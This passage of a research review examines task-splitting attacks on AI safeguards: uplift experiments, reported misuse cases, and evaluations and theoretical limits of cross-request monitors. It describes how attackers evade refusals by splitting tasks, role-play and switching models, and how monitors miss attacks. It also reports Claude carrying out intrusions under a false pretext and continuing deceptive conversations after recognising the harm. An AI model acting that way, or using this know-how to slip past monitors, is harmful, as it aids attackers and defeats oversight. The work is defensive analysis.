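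*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) provides direct evidence on that last point. In a randomised trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of practical tasks, using either language models or only the internet. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with models did somewhat better at intermediate steps. The models had performed well on written biology tests, but this mostly did not translate into better laboratory performance by the people using them.

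This trial can't establish how much the 2026 models would help. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). In one task, 60 participants with models got as far as requesting materials. Of these, 31 made their last attempt with a plan that could not have worked, and 12 of the other 29 succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and the researchers found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Practical skill may therefore have been a smaller obstacle than the trial's main result suggested. Even so, an eight-point gain on a marking scheme doesn't show how many more people would succeed in a laboratory.

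### Where refusals still limited the help

Consultation helped most with biology requests where the missing knowledge has wide legitimate use, because Gemma could ask for it without revealing why. It helped least where the question itself revealed a harmful purpose, and OpenAI's filters also tended to block more of Gemma's questions on those parts of the task. Refusals and filters therefore still gave some protection against an attacker who splits the work, since some parts can't be made to look innocent.

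Blocking may be only part of the explanation. Grok-4.3 also added little on the same parts, although it lacks GPT-5.5's strict filter. It refused the direct requests there, so its training may have had a similar effect. Or perhaps neither consultant could add much to what Gemma could already write with the harness.

The cybersecurity runs show slight evidence of the same limit. In the three failed attempts where Muse-Glimmer consulted Opus, 19 of the 66 replies were explicit refusals. An orchestrator that phrases its questions badly gives the consultant more reason to refuse, which is another way a weak orchestrator fails to make full use of a strong consultant.

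### Training on harmless answers instead of consulting

An attacker can also use a frontier model's answers before starting on the harmful task. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained open-weight models on safeguarded frontier models' answers to harmless chemistry questions, then tested whether the training made the open-weight models better at hazardous chemistry. The trained model no longer needs to consult the stronger one while it works, so it doesn't have to choose good questions or keep track of the replies.

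They measured the share of the capability gap that the training closed. If the open-weight model scores *b* before training and *t* afterwards, and the frontier model scores *f*, the share is

(*t* − *b*) / (*f* − *b*).

For example, if the weak model scores 40 before training and 60 afterwards, and the frontier model scores 90, training recovers 20/50, or 40%, of the gap. The best open-weight model tested, Llama 3.3 70B, recovered a similar share, 38.8%, of its gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B recovered 24.7%, so the weak model's own ability limited the gain here as well.

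Two controls suggest that the frontier model's knowledge mattered. Training the weak models on their own answers, or on textbooks, helped little or made them worse. Training them on the frontier model's answers to questions from more distant sciences, rather than a closely related field, recovered at most 17% of the gap. Those answers were similar in length and style, so the weak models were not merely learning to write like a frontier model.

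Llama recovered 50.9% of the gap when trained on harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 33.7% when trained on a matching set of harmless answers. Safeguards that refused the harmful questions therefore denied the attacker about a third of the possible gain. Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus, a newer and better frontier model, more than made up for that loss, closing 71.1% of the gap measured against the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

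The percentages depend on the scoring method, so they shouldn't be taken too literally. The 38.8% comes from comparing answers with one another. With a marking scheme, the same trained model appeared to have recovered 61.5%. If marking schemes exaggerate gains in this way, the biology scores in the Microsoft study may be inflated too. There were only eight test tasks, all of them written, and the models are now old. Both open-weight and frontier models have improved since then, so the size of the gap, and how much of it harmless answers would close today, would have to be measured again.

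## Task splitting in reported real-world misuse

The experiments show that attackers could benefit from splitting harmful tasks. Evidence that they do so comes from misuse investigations by security companies and AI providers. Published reports often document that someone split a task and sometimes that they used several models, but hardly ever establish that the frontier model added something a weak model could not have supplied.

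### What attackers' prompt logs show

The most direct evidence is in *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, published in August 2026. AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini store a record of users' requests on their own computers. Talos collected these records from machines that attackers had used. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had accidentally exposed them online. Talos could therefore read requests to several companies' models, whereas a provider normally sees only requests to its own models.

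Talos found attackers splitting risky work across sessions and files, and judged this effective. But it doesn't report how many attackers were in its collection or what share of them split their work, so readers can't tell from the logs how common splitting is. Attackers also got help by claiming to own the target system, which Talos lists among the most common methods, or by describing the work as a security competition. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, gave splitting more prominence than Talos did by making it the headline finding.

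The clearest example of splitting in the logs is Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into networks without human supervision. Its operators divided each campaign among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles, and no agent had the whole objective. Talos found several successful break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia, and almost no sign that a model had refused. Talos documents the splitting well but does not report that the operators assigned different roles to different models. The operators also worded their instructions neutrally, so splitting may not be the only reason the models complied.

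Another case in the logs does involve two models. A Spanish-speaking attacker wanted an agent to find flaws in small apps that run inside Telegram. The first model refused, and after a long attempt to persuade it, the attacker switched to an uncensored model. That model did the work quickly, and the agent copied at least one app's user database. The attacker replaced the refusing model rather than combining it with the second. The case also suggests that a frontier model would have added little, because the uncensored one was good enough.

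The best evidence that a model made a real contribution comes from a case in which an attacker with little programming knowledge had it build software for overloading websites with traffic. The attacker first described the project as a test of home equipment. The model objected repeatedly once the real purpose became clear, but by then it had supplied the basic program. It probably provided skill that the attacker lacked, although a good open-weight model might have done the same. The case also shows that seeing earlier requests helps a model prevent misuse only if it recognises their purpose before it has provided most of the assistance.

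Talos concluded that an attacker's skill largely determined the results. Novices produced limited programs they couldn't improve, while experts built sophisticated systems. This resembles the Microsoft finding that the orchestrator limits how much a consultant can add, except that here the orchestrator is a person. But skilled attackers would also have achieved more than novices without AI, so this doesn't show who gained the most from AI.

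### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of splitting. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers had built a system around Claude Code in which Claude divided an attack into technical tasks and other instances of Claude carried them out. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. The attackers also pretended to work for cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was doing defensive testing.

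Anthropic describes tasks split among instances of Claude. It doesn't document any use of other companies' models, and acknowledges that it can't see what people do with them. Claude both divided the work and carried out the intrusions, including the theft of data, so no weak model acted as the orchestrator. The campaign therefore has more in common with DecompBench, where one agent performs every step, than with the experiments that pair a weak model with a consultant.

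It is also unclear how much the splitting mattered, or whether it or the role-play would have worked alone, because the attackers used both together. Anthropic calls the role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part. The instances that did the separate tasks lacked the wider context, but whichever instance divided up an attack presumably had more of it, so the false story would have mattered most there.

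Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at times performing several operations per second. This is strong evidence that the model saved labour and increased the scale of the campaign. The evidence that it gave the attackers abilities they lacked is weaker, because they were well resourced and relied mostly on standard open-source tools. Claude also made their work harder by reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so they had to check its results.

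Anthropic inferred that less experienced groups could now potentially run similar attacks. A professional group's campaign can't establish that, but a later case is better evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone French-speaking activist who used Claude to manage several agents and got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 political and media targets. Anthropic says such a campaign would previously have required a team. But nobody knows how far the same person would have got with an open-weight model.

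### Refusals before and after splitting

Another case from the September 2026 report most closely resembles the laboratory comparison between whole and split tasks. An Iranian user wanted software for spying on people inside Iran and fake login pages for stealing their passwords. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests. Anthropic found that its safeguards "performed less consistently" when the user broke the work into ordinary-looking programming jobs and spread it over later, smaller sessions.

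The effect is in the same direction as in DecompBench, but its size is unknown because Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split requests. The comparison is also less controlled than an experiment, because someone who has just received nine refusals may change the wording and choice of requests as well as their size. The case documents splitting with one company's model, and Anthropic found that the user had Claude build and test tools but not operate them against victims.

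A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided weapons also spread its work over many sessions, so that no single session revealed the purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group ran several instances of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. This helped organise the work, but because the instances were copies of one model, it didn't give the group access to a model that refused different requests. Claude did work that human software engineers would otherwise have done. However, the group already had relevant expertise and equipment, and its one known test firing appears to have failed.

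OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) contains a case closer to pure decomposition. ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking user's direct requests for malicious software, so the user obtained what OpenAI calls "building-block code". The pieces were not malicious in themselves. OpenAI inferred that the user probably assembled them elsewhere, but it could not see activity outside its service. It found no evidence that ChatGPT had given the user abilities unavailable from public sources.

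The same report describes a group of Korean-language accounts that each kept to a narrow kind of technical work. This might have been an attempt to hide a larger project, but software teams divide their work in a similar way. Many other requests from malicious users are just as ordinary. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that promoted political messages through invented people and also asked ChatGPT to extract usernames and format data for worksheets.

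In January 2025, a man blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel. Police said he had earlier used ChatGPT to look for information, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A model has little reason to refuse a question like that. OpenAI said ChatGPT had returned publicly available information and had warned against harmful or illegal activity. The police account did not describe a second model or a deliberate attempt to split a task, so the case is evidence only that a harmless-looking question can be part of a harmful plan.

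### Attackers who used several companies' models

Providers increasingly report attackers who use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one such case. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

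The table compares this case with others in which providers saw signs of several models.

| Case | Reported by | Work given to the provider's own model | Work given to other models | Evidence for the other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of deceptive dating apps | Anthropic | Conversations as invented people | Reply suggestions for paid workers, image editing, moderation | Investigation identified separate roles |
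| Surveillance system in Mali | Anthropic | Software design and engineering | Running the finished system | Investigation found local models |
| AI service for virologists | Anthropic | Software development, editing of research texts | Biology requests that Claude would refuse | Investigation found the routing system |
| Pro-Russian news videos | OpenAI | Scripts, translations, descriptions of scenes | Making the videos | Videos found, but model unknown |
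| Phishing campaign | OpenAI | Emails and software tools | Possible automation with DeepSeek | User's questions only |
| Chinese influence campaigns | OpenAI | Editing of status reports | Monitoring, profiling, translation, writing | User's claims only |

The record of the dating-app case covers several models in detail, but refusals don't explain how the operators divided the work among them. Claude did the deceptive part itself, using more than 4,700 invented identities in conversations with at least 25,000 people over two weeks. Its instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation showed the whole business. In a few conversations Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway. The operators seem to have assigned the other models to jobs that suited them, as a legitimate company might. The operators behind the pro-Russian videos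 probably did something similar, using ChatGPT to turn each short piece of a script into a description that a video model could use.

In the virology case, a company offered access to AI models to researchers in countries that Anthropic does not serve. When Claude would refuse a request, the company's developers sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Some of the research aimed to alter a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous, though Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. The case shows people choosing between models according to what each one refuses, but it is not a clear case of decomposition, because the service could pass on a sensitive request whole. After Anthropic's first round of bans, Claude's known contribution to the virus research was editorial, which is weak evidence that the project depended on Claude.

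The surveillance system in Mali comes closest to the pairing that Jones and colleagues described. A consultant relied mainly on Claude to engineer a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards, and the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic's ban on the account stopped the design work but could not affect the installed system. But the case lacks an important element of the theory, because Anthropic does not report that refusals led the consultant to divide the work this way. An intelligence service has other reasons to keep such a system on its own computers. Claude's work also included objectionable parts, such as removing a requirement for a warrant. It is unknown whether an open-weight model could have done Claude's share of the engineering.

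In the Takaichi case, ChatGPT's documented contribution was editing. OpenAI couldn't confirm the user's claim that colleagues had experimented with local DeepSeek and Qwen models, and people may have planned the campaign without any model. The campaign had little visible effect, and most of the posts OpenAI found attracted almost no attention. ChatGPT's refusal may have weakened the campaign but did not prevent it.

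### How cases come to light

All these cases became public because somebody noticed them. In a separate analysis of cyber misuse, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators identified them. Such a sample is less likely to include the users who split tasks most successfully, because their requests all look harmless. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign because of its sustained activity. An attacker who asked a few modest questions and did everything else on a laptop would leave much less to find, so banned accounts probably understate this kind of splitting.

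Providers choose which cases to publish, which adds a different bias. Anthropic says its September 2026 report covers the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. A provider may describe an elaborate operation at length and leave out hundreds of simple ones. The published cases show that some attackers split tasks, but nobody can calculate from them what share do.

The Talos logs don't depend on a provider noticing the misuse, but they come from people who left their records exposed, and more careful attackers may work differently. Talos also struggled to tell criminals from authorized security testers, since both ask for similar help and may give the same explanation.

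Each provider also sees only part of an operation that uses several services. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an influence operation that it called "A2Z". The following year Anthropic exposed another operation and published details that allowed OpenAI to link it to the same actor. Without those details, the two cases would have appeared separate. Anthropic also suggests that the espionage campaign probably reflects how attackers use other frontier models, which is reasonable, but it can't confirm this from its own records. A later section presents this limited view as a formal result.

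The hardest thing to establish from a case is what the attacker would have done without the frontier model. Anthropic defines uplift as the additional harm caused with AI compared with no AI, and considers speed, scale and depth. The baseline for misuse uplift is instead a weak model. For example, if a hypothetical attacker could break into two websites without AI, ten with an open-weight model and twelve with a frontier model, the frontier model would add ten break-ins compared with no AI, but only two compared with the open-weight model.

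In its 2025 report, OpenAI applied yet another standard, which was whether ChatGPT gave attackers new capabilities that public sources did not offer. By that standard, a model that explains a published technique adds nothing, even if the attacker could not have understood the technique alone. OpenAI's finding of no new capabilities is therefore compatible with Anthropic's view that AI now lets individuals do the work of teams. The cases also come from different periods, and the models improved considerably between them.

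Cases where an attacker carries on without the frontier model after a refusal provide a rough natural comparison with cases where the model helped. The work went ahead in both the Telegram and Takaichi cases, which suggests that the frontier model's help was not essential. But these two cases are a biased sample, because attackers who give up after a refusal seldom leave an operation to report.

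## Tests of monitors that look across many requests

Anthropic exposed the 2025 espionage campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions. Investigators can't do this by hand for every user of a popular service, so researchers have built automatic monitors that judge requests together. They have tested these monitors on split tasks, usually comparing them with a filter that reads one request or conversation at a time.

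### What a filter can learn from one request

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, which introduced the 50-question biology benchmark, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much a single request reveals. They had a model split the benchmark questions, which frontier models refuse, and WMDP questions, which those models answer, into smaller questions. A filter then had to tell which group each smaller question came from. The researchers repeated the test with jailbreak prompts based on the same two groups.

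The filter was Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to label text safe or unsafe. The table gives its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Llama Guard 3 | Split requests | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
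| After training on the attacks | 0.76 | 0.89 |

A jailbreak prompt contains the forbidden request in some form, whereas each prompt in a split attack contains only a piece of it. Training the filter helped against both, but the test conditions favoured the defender. The filter was trained on a fifth of the attack prompts, and the model that wrote those also wrote the test prompts.

An AUC of 0.76 is also of limited use to a provider, which can tolerate few false alarms. If the suspicion scores of harmful and harmless requests followed bell curves of equal width, a filter with this AUC would catch only about 9% of the harmful requests while flagging 1% of the harmless ones. Even 9% may be optimistic, because the harmful and harmless pieces came from different questions. The filter may therefore have learned to recognise dangerous subjects, which would not help it distinguish an attacker from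 a student who asks for the same fact.

### How a stateful monitor works

A stateful monitor judges a request together with earlier ones. It may store the full text of past requests, the model's answers, suspicion scores, or lists of numbers that represent what each request was about. When a new request arrives, the monitor retrieves the relevant history and makes its judgment either before the model writes an answer or afterwards, before the user receives it. If the result passes a threshold, the monitor can refuse the request, end the conversation, block the account or alert a human reviewer.

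In the quiz about Mendelssohn, a filter that checks each request separately receives a question about a concert hall and, later, one about Darwin's date of birth. A stateful monitor that has the final quiz question and has stored the first request could detect that the second answer would complete the set of answers needed, but only if it could identify both requests as coming from the same person or infer that they were probably related. The monitors below differ mainly in how they link requests.

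### Keeping a user's most suspicious requests

The simplest approach is to track each account's requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues first tried a monitor that reads up to about a hundred of a user's latest requests. It worked when many of those requests were harmful, but failed when harmless requests pushed the relevant ones out of the set it read.

The improved version scores every request with the trained Llama Guard and keeps the user's most suspicious ones, up to 30, however old they are. A judge model checks this collection each time the user sends a new request. If it flags the user as pursuing a harmful task, the service denies all further requests from that user.

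Keeping this history raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 when the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger model being better at using information in its prompt. A monitor therefore needs both the stored requests and a judge that can work out what they have in common.

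The monitor has fairly low overhead, since it stores few requests per user and makes one additional model call for each new request. But the researchers do not report a single false-alarm rate that a provider could expect. They simulated users with between 10 and 400 requests and varied the share of requests that served a harmful task. When that share was small, false alarms rose considerably with every judge they tried.

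The design also assumes that a provider can trace all of a person's requests to one account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could use several accounts. They argue that doing so has costs and may look unusual to the provider, and that stricter identity or payment checks would make it harder.

### Judging a conversation as it develops

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor for a single session. After each new message, a prompted language model reads the user's requests so far and estimates how likely they are to serve a harmful goal. To test such monitors, the paper introduces DecomposedHarm, a collection of harmful and harmless tasks divided into steps. In each harmful task, a label marks the step at which the goal becomes achievable.

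In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) retested the prompts from that study. They took 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from DecomposedHarm, most with about seven requests, and had the open-weight model Gemma 4 play both the agent and its tools. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of the harmless runs. With these thresholds, a basic version of the prompt caught 94.4% of the harmful runs, and a version that asked for step-by-step reasoning caught 94.9%.

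The timing of the alarms was much worse. Pramod and colleagues defined a window from when the agent first commits to a harmful action until it carries out the final one. Even with the threshold that gave the best timing, the first alarm fell inside this window in only 13.6% of harmful runs with the basic prompt and 26.1% with step-by-step reasoning. Nearly all the others came too early, often during preparations that were harmless in themselves.

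An early alarm suggests that a monitor is reacting more to the subject of a conversation than to what the agent has done, even when the user really is an attacker. In a further test that points the same way, the researchers altered the harmful runs so that the agent refused the first harmful step. With most of the judge models, monitors designed to judge the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these runs, although nothing harmful had happened.

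These results come from one simulated environment, and 10% is a very generous allowance for false alarms. In a separate test for *TwinGate*, a study described below, a monitor modelled on the same idea also had a false-alarm rate above 10%. On four graphics processors, it handled less than a tenth of the traffic that TwinGate could, and its slowest responses took close to a second. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the test mixed requests from many anonymous users, whereas Yueh-Han and colleagues had designed their monitor for a session with one identifiable user.

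### Reading the answer before the user does

Monitors that read only requests also miss the model's replies, and the danger of a conversation depends on what those replies reveal. Suppose the quiz contestant asks when Darwin was born. The contestant can identify the composer if the model replies "1809", but not if it replies "in the early nineteenth century". The requests are identical in both cases, so a monitor that reads only requests must treat the two conversations alike.

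Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, therefore built TurnGate, which reads the whole conversation plus the answer that the model is about to give. It has no access to the user's other conversations. Its aim is to block the first answer that would make the conversation sufficient for harm. If *x*ₜ is everything the monitor has read by turn *t*, and *g* is the harmful goal, that turn is

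*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) = 1,

where Suff equals 1 if a capable person could achieve *g* with the information in *x*ₜ, and 0 otherwise. In a harmless conversation there is no such turn, and any block is a false alarm. In a harmful one, blocking after *t*\* is too late, while blocking earlier denies answers that were not yet dangerous.

To train the monitor, the researchers had an automated attacker pursue 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity and recorded the turn at which it had learned enough for the goal. They paired these with 400 harmless goals that used similar technical vocabulary. Each goal had 20 conversations, for a total of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the labelled turns and then by reinforcement learning that penalised missed attacks, false alarms and premature blocks.

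Shen and colleagues report that TurnGate detected more harmful conversations than monitors that ignore the answer, and refused fewer harmless ones. The test is demanding because the harmless conversations share vocabulary with the harmful ones. However, the labels depend on an evaluator that knew the attacker's goal, while TurnGate has to infer the goal from the conversation, which is harder when several goals, most of them innocent, would explain the same questions.

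The monitor has only four billion parameters, so it takes little compute to run, but it has to check every answer and can delay what the user sees. Sun, Zhao and colleagues point out that a service using this kind of design must either hold back the text until the check is finished or show the beginning of an answer that it can't take back.

### Connecting requests from different accounts

None of these monitors would detect someone who spreads a task over several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a monitor that has access to the activity of all users.

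An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to a cluster of similar activity, which can come from different accounts. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries. If the new request is suspicious enough, or the cluster has accumulated enough evidence from different sessions, a second judge reads the entries together and decides whether to refuse the request. Comparing a request with a limited number of clusters is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request.

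In the attacks, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b divided cybersecurity exercises among copies of GPT-5.2, each given a narrow task described as ordinary engineering. On ten hard exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none alone and 37% to 40% with this help. The researchers mixed the resulting conversations with harmless ones from coding and web agents. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

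| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

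Connecting accounts helped. When both monitors caught 85% of attacks in the larger stream, the new one refused fewer than half as many harmless conversations as the ordinary one. It also caught attacks about 30% earlier. The second judge is slow, but the system uses it so rarely that about 99% of requests took hardly any longer.

The ordinary monitor caught more than half of the attacks without connecting requests, so many attacks must have included at least one part that looked suspicious on its own. These attacks were therefore not pure decompositions. The harmless traffic consisted mostly of ordinary software and web tasks rather than matched controls, which are harmless users' requests for the same help that the attacker needed, so false alarms might be considerably more common among security professionals.

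Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. The researchers changed the design because of two kinds of failure. Related requests sometimes ended up in separate clusters, which delayed the alarm, and ambiguous requests stayed in memory so long that they caused false alarms. Unexpectedly, the monitor also helped catch ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variants of the same prompt after switching accounts. The researchers say that an attacker who works hard to disguise a task can still complete part of it.

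### Monitoring without any user data

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes that the provider has no reliable information about who sent a request. Its monitor receives a single anonymous stream of requests from all users and compares each request with the whole stored history.

The pieces of one task may have little in common. A program that groups texts by meaning would put the question about the Elbphilharmonie near other questions about concert halls, far from the one about Darwin. TwinGate therefore uses two encoders, which are programs that turn text into numbers. The researchers trained one on harmful goals that other models had split into pieces, so that it gives similar numbers to pieces of the same goal and keeps harmless requests at a distance. TwinGate raises an alarm when this encoder places a new request close enough to a single earlier one. The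 other encoder compares ordinary meaning and runs first. If a new request is nearly identical to an earlier one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision, so popular harmless questions don't set off alarms just because many people ask them.

On goals that were not in its training data, TwinGate blocked at least one piece in more than 76% of harmful tasks, with false alarms on fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test, its first block came at request 2.65 on average, so an attacker had typically received one or two answers by then. An automated attacker that could adapt to being blocked achieved its goal about 99% of the time without TwinGate and 9% with it, or at most 18% when it knew exactly how TwinGate worked.

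These are the best figures of any monitor described here, but the harmless requests were probably easy to recognise. Most came from general collections of questions and instructions, and the researchers had removed any that a safety filter flagged, so few would have asked for the same pieces as an attack. An encoder is also limited in what it can learn, because nothing in the two quiz questions links them unless one already knows the quiz. TwinGate therefore probably succeeds largely by recognising pieces that resemble familiar kinds of harmful goals. Sun, Zhao and colleagues later tested versions of several of these monitors against matched controls and accounts that a provider could not link, and the results were far worse, as the next section describes.

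TwinGate is fast because its encoders are small. On four graphics processors, it handled more than 1,700 requests per second, compared with about 200 for filters built on models of around seven billion parameters. Even its slowest responses usually took less than 0.3 seconds. Memory is a tighter constraint than speed, because one processor can hold about six million past requests, or roughly an hour of traffic at full speed. By merging similar entries, TwinGate kept most of its accuracy with storage for a quarter of the requests in the test, even when the pieces of each attack arrived as far apart as possible. To connect requests made weeks apart, a large service would still need far more storage and would have to retain information about what all its users had asked.

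### Why most flagged users may be harmless

When attackers are rare, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of only 1% can still flag far more harmless users than attackers. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and that a monitor detects 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users there are 100 attackers, of whom the monitor flags 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless users. Of the 10,089 flagged users, about one in 112 is an attacker.

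In general, if *p* is the share of users who are attackers, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged users who are attackers is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Catching more attackers would hardly change the result. Even a monitor that caught all of them would flag about 100 harmless users for each attacker. Reducing false alarms matters much more. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless users instead of 1%, about one flagged user in 23 would be an attacker. At 10%, the limit in the test by Pramod and colleagues, only about one in 1,100 would be. For half of the flagged users to be attackers, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless user in 11,000.

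Network security researchers have long known about this problem, as Sun, Zhao and colleagues note, but it is easy to overlook in a test where attacks are common. Even the larger stream in the study by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues had one harmful conversation for every 100 harmless ones, with 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless. At that size, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 harmless conversations. If attacks were a hundred times rarer, there would still be about 400 of these refusals but only two or three harmful conversations.

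The published rates also measure different things, so they can't simply be put into the formula. TwinGate's 0.2% applies to each request. If errors were independent, someone who sent 100 harmless requests would have up to an 18% chance of at least one refusal. But errors are probably concentrated among people who work on sensitive subjects, so most users would never be refused and a few would be refused repeatedly.

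The harm from a false alarm depends on what the provider does next. Refusing one answer is a nuisance, but closing an account could make someone lose their work. A provider can reduce the harm by using the first alarm only to trigger a closer check. In the example, suppose this second check confirms 90% of the flagged attackers and clears 99% of the flagged harmless users. About 45% of the users still flagged would then be attackers, but the provider would miss 19% of attackers instead of 10%. This calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. Many of the same things would probably mislead another model reading the same requests, so the second check needs a different kind of evidence, such as who the customer is and what the work is for.

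## What a provider cannot tell from the requests it sees

TwinGate and the clustering monitor by Brown and colleagues look for related requests across accounts. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun and colleagues ask whether any such monitor can work when nothing visible connects an attacker's accounts. They prove a result about an ideal monitor and then test real ones. In both cases, the difficulty is stopping attackers without refusing many matched controls, which are harmless requests for the same help.

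### Two worlds with the same requests

Suppose the provider in the quiz example receives a question about the location of the Elbphilharmonie from one account and a question about Darwin's year of birth from another. Both accounts might belong to the contestant, who combines the answers and names Mendelssohn. Or the questions might come from a tourist and a biology student who never meet. The wording, accounts and timing are the same in both cases, so the provider cannot tell from these requests which is true.

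A rule based only on this record must give the same decisions in both worlds. The record is identical in each world when the first request arrives, so the first decision is the same. The records are then still identical when the second request arrives, and so on. If the rule involves chance, the probability of each decision is the same in both worlds. Allowing both requests lets the contestant win in the first world and causes no harm in the second. Refusing either request stops the contestant in the first world but turns away an innocent person in the second.

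A more capable monitor has the same limitation. It can summarise the requests, compare their meanings or read the model's draft answers, but all of this depends on the same requests, so the results are the same in both worlds. Reading the answers can still be useful because the provider can hold back a dangerous detail, though it would also hold that detail back from the student.

Sun and colleagues distinguish the requests that a provider can link, for instance through a shared account, from the requests whose answers reach the same person. The two groups can differ because one person may use several accounts, and several employees who never exchange answers may use one company account. A monitor that keeps a separate record for each account will miss a task spread over several of them. If it instead keeps one record for everybody, it will treat strangers as if they were working together.

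The argument shows that the provider can't be certain who combines the answers, but not that the two worlds are equally likely. If two new accounts requested matching halves of a very unusual program within a minute of each other, a provider could reasonably suspect a single user. Working out how much protection such guesses can give requires a stronger assumption.

### The price of stopping an attack

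Sun and colleagues assume that each request for a particular piece is equally likely to be the attacker's, given everything the provider can observe. Suppose ten harmless users ask when Darwin was born, 40 ask where the Elbphilharmonie is, and the contestant asks each question once. If the provider wants a 50% chance of refusing the contestant's question about Darwin, it must expect to refuse five of the ten harmless users too. For the same chance of refusing the contestant's question about the Elbphilharmonie, it must expect to refuse 20 of the 40. To stop the contestant for certain while refusing the fewest harmless requests, the provider must refuse everyone who asks about Darwin, including the ten harmless users.

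Now let *D* be the sum of these minimum costs over all the tasks the provider wants to stop, and *B* the number of matched controls it expects to block. If the attacker has one attempt at each piece, the lowest success rate that the provider can guarantee for every task is

max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

A provider can reach this limit with a crude rule. With probability *B*/*D*, it refuses everyone the least requested piece of each task, and otherwise it refuses nothing. No rule does better under the same assumptions.

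The paper's data contain 11,393 matched controls, and *D* is 1,998, so stopping every task would mean blocking 17.5% of the controls, the figure quoted earlier. If the provider blocks 1% of the controls, *B* is about 114 and the attacker's success rate is 1 − 114/1,998, or about 94%. Halving the success rate would mean blocking 8.8% of the controls.

The 2.2% would be enough to stop the quarter of the tasks that are easiest to stop. If the provider spread it over all the tasks instead, it would only reduce the success rate on each to 87%. Concentrating on the easiest quarter looks better on average but leaves the other tasks with no protection.

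These percentages don't depend on how busy the service is, because *B* and *D* would both be ten times larger if ten times as many harmless users asked for every piece. They do depend on how demand is distributed across the pieces, since refusing a piece that no harmless user wants affects no harmless users. The percentages also fall when several tasks need the same piece. When the researchers merged pieces so that 80% of them were shared between tasks, the share of harmless requests that had to be refused to stop every harmful task fell from 17.5% to 13.4%.

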